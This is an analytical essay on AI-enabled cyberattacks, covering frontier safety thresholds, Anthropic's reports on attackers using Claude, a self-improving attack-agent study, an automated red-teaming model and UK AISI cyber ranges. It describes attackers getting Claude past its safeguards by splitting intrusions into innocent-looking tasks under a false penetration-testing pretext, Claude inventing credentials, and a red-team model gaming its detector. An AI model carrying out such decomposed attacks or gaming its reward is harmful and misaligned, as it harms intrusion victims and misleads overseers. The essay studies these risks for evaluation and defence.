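At the critical level, Google must develop and test safeguards and write a safety case. An internal governance body must then accept the remaining risk before outsiders get access to the model. Google also recommends protecting the model's parameters against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It considers stronger security probably unwarranted, partly because automated defence could limit the damage from a stolen model.

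When assessing the remaining risk, Google can consider whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single decision, since one more such model may add little danger. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful release can lower the standard for all the others.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Google was less definite about Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026 with a 217-page safety report. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the accompanying summary of the safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". A developer that can't rule out a threshold can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause the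 harm in question, so it has to rely on safeguards or restrict access.

Google restricted access to Argon, offering it first to trusted cybersecurity partners because of its advanced cyber capabilities, The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model to hunt security bugs?*. In October it did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model for software engineering and security. Without guardrails, Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on a test of whether attackers could exploit them, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing security flaws* (2026). Those scores alone can't show whether Carbon has reached the critical level, which depends on how much harm the model would add.

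### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In most of the misuse DeepMind catalogued, attackers asked AI for help. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using AI to carry out most of its attack, and described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

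The operators had built a framework around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for a security company testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

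Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. In its announcement of the findings, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent between one and four hours finding a vulnerability, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

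Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests to Claude, and could see only what happened on its own service. Its full report applies the figure to tactical work, but its announcement applies it to the whole campaign. Tactical work excludes building the framework and choosing the targets, which may have required much of the skill. The announcement originally claimed thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The corrected rate is still good evidence that nobody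 was typing the commands by hand, but it doesn't show how good Claude's decisions were.

Outsiders can check very little of the account. Anthropic does not name the victims or explain why it attributes the campaign to China. It also gives no indicators of compromise (internet addresses, file signatures and other traces that security teams could look for in their own records). Protecting victims may be a good reason to withhold some of this. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use AI more. But an account designed only to impress would probably have left out the invented credentials and the small number of successful intrusions.

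If the account is broadly right, it exposes a weakness in testing one stage of an attack at a time. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing tools and focused its own development on connecting them. Claude wrote exploit code, but it also did the work of people who would otherwise have run the tools, read the output and decided what to try next. DeepMind's experts had to divide that work among seven stages. A model could do modestly on tests of each stage and still save an attacker a lot of labour by carrying the operation from one stage to the next.

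### Anthropic's September 2026 report

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published several more cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), all from operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives no total number of victims, and its figures mix organisations that attackers only targeted with those they broke into.

| Operation | Organisations | Work done by AI | Work done by people |
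|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 targeted | Rebuilding malware, running commands in victims' networks, renewing stolen access on a schedule | Choosing each target, refining the workflows |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | No overall count; one breach exposed about 200 customers of a software provider | Exploring systems, writing and running scripts, extracting data | Setting general goals |
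| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | Roughly 50 targeted | Searching for new vulnerabilities, collecting documents on a schedule | Building the workflows, using their output, taking part in intrusions |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal | Roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, as well as earlier victims | Testing and exploiting web applications without supervision | Setting the scope for each target |
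| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targeted, at least 14 entered | Reconnaissance, code review, checking findings | Directing the agents, publishing stolen data |

Anthropic reports that attackers gave Claude widely varying degrees of autonomy. Some used it as a conversational assistant for writing malware. Others had it run commands against victims while a person made every targeting decision. In the most autonomous intrusions, groups of agents worked against several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision. A few jobs ran on a schedule with no human involvement. The same group could use several of these arrangements. GTG-20006, for example, chose its targets by hand but used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access.

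People remained heavily involved throughout in selecting targets, making money from the results and reviewing what the AI had found. These decisions take little time compared with searching a network, so an attacker gains less by automating them. Mistakes in these decisions could also harm the attacker most, for instance if an agent picked a target that its operator wanted to leave alone.

GTG-20006 had also automated an improvement loop. AI agents tested the group's malware against security products, then modified and rebuilt it until it escaped detection. The products' detection results provided the automatic score that such a loop needs. A new detection rule used to force attackers into a laborious rewrite, but against this group it may have given defenders much less time. The case supports the DeepMind researchers' warning that existing evaluations neglected evasion, which was the skill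 at which their weak test model did best.

Anthropic says that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations it describes. It also says that it picked the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse, so we can't use them to estimate the share of all attackers who work this way. Operations that Anthropic failed to detect are also missing, as are those that relied only on other companies' models.

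*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample: accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the 832 accounts had used AI to create offensive tools such as malware, the most common use. This is consistent with DeepMind's survey, in which weaponisation required a lot of resources. But the high share may partly reflect that people use Claude for all kinds of programming, and the bans don't show whether the tools worked or how much effort AI saved.

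Outsiders can check more in several of the 2026 cases than they could for GTG-1002. Anthropic lists indicators of compromise for several groups and notes that in July Microsoft had independently described GTG-20006's attacks through hotel wireless networks. This is useful evidence that the intrusions happened, but weaker evidence for Anthropic's account of how much of the work Claude did, because Microsoft could not see the conversations.

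### Cheaper attacks and worse attacks

The cases show that AI let these attackers do much more, but not that a beginner could have done the same. This is weaker than Anthropic's claim, which opened the news site CyberScoop's coverage, that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. Two members of GTG-10007 were studying computer and communication engineering, and one of them had interned at a security company. GTG-50020 had a history of intrusions before it turned to AI companies. The hacktivist is the best example of one person doing what might once have needed a team, but even that person directed the development of specialised tools.

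No one has directly measured how much AI saves attackers, either. DeepMind's experts estimated what old attacks would cost without AI, while Anthropic timed new attacks that used it. One ShinyHunters affiliate used Claude to go from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, but we don't know how long the same person would have needed without it.

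Costs may plausibly have fallen, however. Suppose that an attempt costs $20,000 and succeeds one time in ten. An attacker then needs more than $200,000 per success to make a profit. If AI reduces the cost to $2,000, any target worth more than $20,000 becomes profitable. Many small organisations would then become worth attacking, though the most that anyone could gain from the richest target would not change.

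Anthropic similarly treats autonomy and harm as separate, and reports that several of the most serious compromises came from operations where a person directed every step. Most of the techniques were familiar. Some groups found new vulnerabilities, and GTG-10007's workflow produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month, but Anthropic says no operation depended on an entirely new kind of attack. This agrees with DeepMind's 2025 conclusion that AI mainly added speed and scale.

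Severe attacks could become more common, as well as small ones. People who are more willing to cause destruction could become able to afford attacks that once required a state's budget. Many attacks at once can also do damage that the same attacks could not do one by one, because defenders have a limited number of people to repair systems. Companies that share a software supplier can all be compromised together, and in another of the ShinyHunters cases the attacker took data from thousands of organisations through one supplier. Google's threshold can cover these possibilities because it refers to expected harm, which rises when severe attacks become more likely, even if each does no more damage than before.

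None of the operations Anthropic describes came near tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But most of the attackers were spies or thieves, who had little reason to destroy the systems they entered. At one energy company, the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control the current flowing through electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. If that was true, the damage was limited partly by what they wanted to do with the access.

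## An experiment with self-improving attack agents, and what to publish about such tools

GTG-20006 had AI agents rebuild its malware until security products stopped detecting it. In May 2025, researchers at Princeton, Microsoft and the University of California, Irvine had already measured how much a loop of this kind could improve an attack agent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent's success rate rose by more than 40%. The improvement took the equivalent of eight hours on one H100 (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) and cost less than $36.

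The 40% is a relative increase. The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt, so a 40% rise takes it to about 81%. The tasks came from a competition for high-school students, and much of the gain came from letting the agent try again.

### The attacker and the test

Wei and colleagues imagine an attacker who can modify an agent freely but has limited computing power, no expert knowledge and no stronger model to consult. The agent can learn only from the results of its own attempts at a task. The researchers imposed this restriction so they could attribute any improvement to the model itself. A real attacker could also let the agent search the web, or could read through its failures and correct it by hand, so the experiment probably understates what a determined person could do with the same model.

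They give two reasons why hacking suits this kind of loop. Success is usually unmistakable, which provides the automatic score the loop needs, and hacking can make a lot of money. Ransomware alone brings in over a billion dollars a year, so an attacker may find it worthwhile to pay for many attempts.

The agent combined Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, with a scaffold from an earlier study of capture-the-flag tasks. By default, it had 20 rounds per attempt, each consisting of one action by the model and the response to it. The main benchmark was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 tasks. The researchers dropped ten that no longer worked, used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the test. They also tried the agent on 200 tasks from a New York University competition and on the 40 tasks of Cybench, a harder set drawn from four other competitions.

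The attacker can spend the budget in five ways. Three apply during an attack: starting again after a failure, allowing more rounds per attempt, and having the model read the record of its last failure and write advice for the next attempt. The other two use the practice tasks beforehand. In self-training, the attacker trains the model on the agent's successful attempts. In workflow refinement, the model rewrites the part of the scaffold that controls how the agent plans, reasons and uses its tools.

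The paper's appendix counts the tasks left unsolved and gives the computing costs, from which the following gains can be worked out.

| Change to the agent | Test tasks solved, out of 36 | Relative change | Approximate GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts instead of one | 20.9 → 29.0 | +39% | 2.4 |
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | 19.8 → 20.9 | +6% | Under 2.5 |
| Ten attempts, with new advice after each failure | 19.8 → 29.3 | +48% | 5.3 |
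| Self-training, five passes over the data | 19.8 → 19.2 | −3% | 7.1 |
| Workflow refinement, two revisions | 19.8 → 22.8 | +15% | 5.5 |

The first row starts from a slightly higher baseline of 58%, apparently because that figure comes from a different sample of runs.

The results support the headline claim. With new advice after each failure, the agent solved 29.3 of 36 tasks (81.4%), just over 40% above the baseline. This took ten attempts, within the budget's limit of 15. The $36 covers the whole test set, so the attacker spends about a dollar per task.

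Simply trying again does almost as well. Wei and colleagues rank revised advice as the most dangerous of the five methods, but after ten attempts its lead is only 0.3 of a task, and each attempt costs about twice as much as a plain repeat. They note that the success rate after *k* attempts often follows a curve of the form

*R*(*k*) ≈ exp(*a* *k*<sup>−*b*</sup>)

where *a* is negative and *b* has to be positive for success to rise with *k*. The results for one and ten attempts give *a* ≈ −0.54 and *b* ≈ 0.40. If the curve continues to hold, the 33 plain attempts that the budget allows would solve about 87% of the tasks. This is an extrapolation, but it makes the ranking of the two methods look much less secure than the finding that both of them work.

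The formula for independent attempts would predict a far larger gain. An agent with a 58% chance of solving every task would have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing all ten attempts at a given task, yet the real agent still failed to solve about seven of the 36 tasks. It could solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and repeated attempts help little with the latter.

Allowing more rounds per attempt stopped helping at 40, often because the agent got stuck. In one 60-round attempt, it repeated itself from the fifth round to the end. The results for self-training conflict. According to the main text, the model trained for five passes consistently beat the original on the test tasks, but the appendix shows slightly more failures for the trained model. The training data contained only 33 successful attempts. After ten passes, the agent got stuck on a single response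 about twice as often as before.

### Targets that reset and targets that remember

An attacker can make ten attempts without penalty only if the target resets after each failure. Wei and colleagues call such a target non-stateful. For example, an attacker can take apart a program copied onto their own computer as often as they like, or keep guessing at a file of scrambled passwords without anyone noticing.

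A stateful target keeps the effects of earlier actions. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, or a website may block an address that sends a suspicious database query. Wei and colleagues allow the attacker one attempt against such a target, which rules out repetition and revised advice, the two methods with the largest gains. Of the remaining methods, workflow refinement has the best result in the table, at 15%. The attacker can practise on a copy of the target, but must first learn enough about the target to build one.

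Many real attacks involve both kinds. An attacker can search a copy of widely used software for flaws in private, with as many attempts as the budget allows, and may then get only one chance to use a flaw against a company that is watching its network. The 40% applies to the private search. An attacker who owns a copy of a security product can also test malware against it repeatedly, which may help explain why GTG-20006 could automate that job.

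Most test networks reset too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites the 40% result and proposes adding AI defenders that monitor the network, strengthen it and respond to the intruder during the attack. Such a test would show how much of an improvement remains when the target reacts.

### Why the search for a better workflow is noisy

Workflow refinement could be the most useful method to an attacker in the long run, because a better scaffold can be reused against many targets. But the model that proposes new workflows receives very little information about each one. Its feedback is the share of the 54 practice tasks that the agent solved, which depends partly on luck.

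Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task. Its score on one run through the 54 tasks will typically be off by six or seven percentage points. If the search tries ten workflows that are all exactly as good as the original, the best of them will score about 70% on average, and the search will keep it as an improvement when it was only lucky.

Wei and colleagues ran each workflow five times, which in this example cuts the gain from luck from about ten points to fewer than five. Their results still varied widely from one workflow to the next. The agent solved 22.8 of the test tasks after two revisions and 22.6 after nine, so the last seven brought no visible benefit. An attacker could get a clearer signal from more runs, but testing already takes up almost all the GPU time in a revision, at about 2 GPU-hours compared with 0.06 for writing the new workflow.

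### What small practice tasks leave open

On the harder test sets, with one attempt per task, the agent failed an average of 37.4 of the 40 Cybench tasks and 193.5 of the 200 New York University tasks. More attempts helped there too, but the researchers tried revised advice, self-training and workflow refinement only on the high-school tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a moderately competent agent can improve itself cheaply, but not that a self-improvement loop can turn an agent that fails at hard tasks into one that solves them.

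Thirty-six tasks is also a small sample. The researchers' confidence intervals account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. If we treat the 36 as a random sample of similar tasks, a measured success rate of 81% means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%. Like other capture-the-flag tasks, these contain a deliberately planted flaw and leave out most of the work of a real intrusion.

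We also can't apply the 40% gain to other models. An agent that solves 58% of the tasks at the start can achieve a relative gain of at most 72%, while one that starts at 95% can gain only about 5%. A small relative gain may mean only that the tasks have become too easy.

The best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. In July 2026, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer ran 39 of the Cybench tasks with a limit on the cost of each attempt (*Beyond Success Rate*, 2026). With a limit of $2.10, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86.4% of them, or 76.1% counting only successes that cost $0.80 or less. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% with the $2.10 limit.

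The agent in the 2025 experiment had solved about 6.5% of Cybench in a single attempt. The set-ups differ, and newer models may have seen solutions to these public tasks in training, but changing the model seems to have raised scores far more than the improvement loop did. Safeguards changed the scores just as drastically. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 attempts, so its score doesn't measure what it could do with its safeguards removed.

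Kassianik and colleagues found that extra money helped much less with defence. They had models investigate recorded attacks by searching security logs. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The researchers think success at this task depends more on choosing the right searches than on reasoning for longer. They tested this with one model on one public set of logs, which is too little evidence to conclude that attackers generally gain more from a larger budget than defenders do.

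Other work from 2026 supports the main lesson about budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger token budgets substantially improved performance in cybersecurity and several other fields. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed-budget test can understate each new generation's abilities by more than the last's. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, also concluded that testers need large budgets to understand recent models, and AISI has seen the same effect in its simulated networks. The Decoder reported that AISI's agents solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens.

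*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a substantially larger token budget made almost no difference to one model's results on Cybench, so evaluators have to measure this effect for each model.

### Reporting a curve and leaving a margin

A score depends on the model, the scaffold and the attacker's budget, so evaluators should plot success rates across a range of budgets. Wei and colleagues plot such a curve for each of their methods, which lets readers find the best method at any given budget. The budget should include the attacker's practice, and evaluators should plot separate curves for targets that reset between attempts and targets that retain information from earlier attempts.

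At a minimum, Wei and colleagues want evaluators to increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped. Few evaluators had done this. Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier evaluations, including ones by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American AI institutes, and found that none had tried revised advice, self-training or workflow refinement.

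A curve still covers only the methods the evaluators thought of. After a model's release, attackers may get better scaffolds and cheaper computing, and they can use newer models to write scaffolds for older ones, so evaluators need to leave a margin. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 50% of a set of tasks. If attackers can later multiply the success rate by 1.4, a model that scores 36% in testing will cross that line, and the developer should therefore require the stronger safeguards at 36%.

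However, the 40% figure is a poor general margin because it came from one weak model, simple methods and $36 of spending. It would be better to estimate a margin for each model. A separate team could spend several times the expected attacker's budget on improving the agent, and the developer could base its decision on the result.

Developers can also set a margin in money. If the cost of reaching a given success rate halves every six months, an attack that costs $8,000 today will cost $1,000 in 18 months. A developer that expects its model to be in use for 18 months and is concerned about attackers with $1,000 should therefore look at today's success rate for $8,000. The six-month halving is an assumption, and a single better scaffold could make costs fall faster, as the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's results shows.

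Near the top of the scale there is no room for a margin. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of its individual cyber tasks, even with a modest budget of 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a person only 12 hours, so finding where these models start to become unreliable requires harder tests.

Curves may also matter in court. Wei points out in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that American negligence law considers whether a risk was foreseeable. A developer whose own tests showed what an attacker could achieve with $36 would find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

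### Models trained to attack other models

Improvement loops can also produce tools for attacking AI models themselves. Developers increasingly automate their red teaming. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA describe a way to train a small model to do this. The method starts from a plain-language description of an unwanted behaviour, such as writing malware. A larger model turns the description into many specific cases and a marking scheme. The small model then writes attacks, a target model responds, and a judge model marks the responses. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacks that work.

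For the kinds of misbehaviour used in training, the share of successful attacks rose from 33.9% to 85%. For new kinds, the same version of the model improved only from 20.9% to 29.4%, although another version reached 37.8%. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the first comparison used an AI judge and a rubric, as the training had, while the second used separate programs that detect particular behaviours. The targets were small open-weight models, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work against the leading companies' systems.

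The small model had been through safety training, but the researchers still turned it into an effective attacker. When they rewarded the model directly using a single automatic detector, it more often learned to satisfy the detector without achieving the real goal.

A developer could use the finished model to search a new product for weaknesses before release, but someone who wants to misuse the product could run the same search. Padmakumar and colleagues hope to find out whether the successful attacks can help train more resistant models. Coding agents can now improve the algorithms that generate attacks on language models, so a published algorithm may be only a starting point for stronger ones.

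### Open release, vetted access and withholding

Wei and colleagues released their code. They acknowledged that attackers could adopt their methods but judged that the benefits of better risk assessment outweighed the danger. Padmakumar and colleagues also accept that red-teaming methods can help attackers, but believe that access to them helps developers on balance. They published their training method in detail and took their test goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Neither group measured how much its work would help attackers or defenders, so both conclusions are judgements.

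There are good reasons for open release. It reaches small companies, students and researchers whom no developer would think to invite, and it lets other people check the work. Readers can see the conflicting results for self-training only because Wei and colleagues published so much detail. Secrecy would also have achieved little in their case, since anyone can think of rerunning a failed attempt or asking a model what went wrong. Shevlane and colleagues most wanted to protect techniques that were hard to develop, and these were not.

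*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need offensive agents of their own. It describes an attacker who wants to profit from many different victims but mainly lacks the human labour to do so. Defenders would benefit from finding common flaws before such an attacker does. But this is a better argument for building the tools than for giving them to everyone, because a finished tool also solves the attacker's labour problem. People who couldn't write an improvement loop could also download a published one, and Wei and colleagues themselves warn that self-improvement could help less skilled attackers.

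The balance also depends on how quickly anyone can fix the flaws a tool finds. A company that hosts its own model can retrain it or add a filter for every user at once. A hospital may take months to fix its network, and nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Vetted access is meant to give defenders a head start. OpenAI, for example, verifies users in tiers. Kassianik and colleagues passed the first tier, but the specialised model gpt-5.5-cyber requires a higher one. If a tool stays on the developer's servers, the developer can also monitor its use and withdraw it. However, vetting can exclude independent researchers, and credentials don't prove good intentions. One member of GTG-10007 had interned at a security company.

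Withholding is especially useful for tests, because models can't train on unpublished tasks. Irregular keeps its challenges private and promised to explain one in full as an example. But withholding means outsiders have to trust that the other challenges are sound, and it may leave defenders unprepared for a method that attackers discover themselves.

A research team can also publish the success curve and the costs, but show the scaffold only to vetted reviewers and send working attacks only to the developers who can fix the weaknesses. Full release was reasonable for an agent that failed more than 90% of Cybench tasks. But replacing the model inside a scaffold can take very little work, so anyone releasing a scaffold now should first test it with the strongest model available, and expect that somebody will soon run it with a better one.

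## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The agent that Wei and colleagues improved worked on short puzzles, each with one planted flaw. Testers need a whole network to learn whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI, a government body founded in 2023 that often gets access to models before their release, has built several simulated ones. In April 2026, the best model completed the first network in three of ten attempts. By December, two models were completing a much harder one in every uninterrupted run.

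### From single tasks to whole attacks

AISI started in 2023 by probing models through chat, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks ranging from technical non-expert to expert level. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

AISI then built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a small corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, and AISI added weaknesses that lead to the goal.

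AISI also set larger token budgets for harder tests, allowing models up to 2.5 million tokens on the easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on a range. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so its failures on a range show only what it couldn't do within that budget.

### What ten attempts can establish

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three successful attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three successful attempts.

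It did not complete Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed both ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for this version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as well as the counts used to calculate the intervals in the table.

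| Range | Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the simplest textbook method. If a fraction *p* of *n* attempts succeed, the ends of the interval are

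[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For three successes in ten, this gives 10.8% and 60.3%.

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version is probably better, since it also completed a range that the earlier one had failed to complete, but ten attempts can't show that its success rate doubled. gentic.news reports two successes in ten for GPT-5.5 instead of three, a difference too small to matter here.

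The May tests do show that a model can complete each of these attacks. They are also relevant to the timing of evaluations, because the developer may keep training a model after the testers have finished, and AISI warns that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version of the same model.

The success rate on a long attack can also rise suddenly. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that got each step right 90% of the time would complete only 3.4% of its attacks. At 96.3% per step it would complete 30%, and at 98.4% it would complete 60%. This is a rough picture, because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often retry them, but it helps explain how a range can go unsolved for a long time before several models complete it within weeks.

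More attempts would narrow the intervals but would still cover only the same two networks. *RangeFactory* (2026) criticises existing ranges for relying on a few fixed scenarios designed by experts, and describes a system that builds new ranges automatically. The system starts with many small environments that each contain one vulnerability. AI agents combine these into a network with a route from one machine to the next, and other agents carry out the whole attack to confirm that it is possible. The system produced 1,148 ranges with 287 distinct attack chains. Leading attack agents were much better at early break-ins than at continuing through the network, so the difficulty of sustaining an attack is not peculiar to AISI's two designs, although the new ranges also contain planted routes.

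### The cyber time horizon

Two ranges are also too few to measure a trend, so AISI uses its individual tasks for that. A model's cyber time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks of this kind that AISI expects the model to complete 80% of the time. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

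To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Over two years, doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon by 8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34.

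The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software-engineering results collected by METR, a research non-profit.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 8 hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, yet Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time at these tasks, so the comparison could exaggerate the jump. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated leap or the start of a faster trend.

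AISI could not settle that question with these tasks because the models had stopped failing them. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the token limit, and always solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit. AISI can therefore tell that these models have long horizons but can't measure them precisely.

AISI can still calculate a horizon for these models only because of its low limit of 2.5 million tokens. It keeps the limit and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that both lead it to understate what the models can do.

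AISI's ranges were also becoming too easy. Sperisen and colleagues took the April results as a sign that models might soon solve all ranges made up of passive, vulnerable systems. If every leading model passes a test, testers can't use it to tell which model is most dangerous, so AISI needed a network that was harder to break into.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network's Windows systems are divided into three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection (security software on the machines) operates automatically.

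AISI did not deliberately build a route to the goal into Zero Energy. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and did not find a complete route. The Last Ones, by contrast, was certain to contain a weakness.

The agent starts on a machine with standard penetration-testing tools and a connection to the network, but it has no account on the network. Its objective is to obtain the password hash of the research domain's main administrator. The hash is a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use as a credential. AISI told the models the objective and gave them no hints. Like the flag in a capture-the-flag task, the correct hash proves that the agent has broken in.

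On 1 December 2026, AISI announced the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | 95% interval for the true success rate | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 74–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even if we count that run as a failure, the interval for its success rate is 65–99%. This small sample is more informative than the earlier ones because the results are so one-sided. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors is far too large to be luck, although Sol's failures don't rule out occasional success, since even ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%.

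GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and the median cost was $168. At the $500,000 salary that Google DeepMind's researchers assumed, that would pay for about 40 minutes of a security specialist's time. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

A price cut explains part of the fall in cost from one Astra model to the next. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026). That alone would have reduced the cost from $429 to about $343. The further fall to $168 suggests that the newer model used about half as many tokens, assuming that both models used input and output tokens in similar proportions.

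AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* notes that AISI raised its expectations throughout 2026 and that progress still exceeded them. AISI now says it has no evidence that the acceleration will slow down. This gives a company planning its defences little reason to assume a pause, although it is not a forecast.

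The models also surprised AISI by designing experiments to test hypotheses about the protected services, combining what they had learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and thinks it may indicate a greater ability to solve problems without help. The earlier ranges may also have given models less reason to behave this way, since an agent that can find a planted weakness doesn't need to do research. However, Zero Energy gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same reason to do research, and it failed, so the test alone can't explain the change.

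### What made the test easier, and what made it harder

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the public versions to do. OpenAI had rated both Astra models at its highest level of cyber risk, and AISI says its results support that rating.

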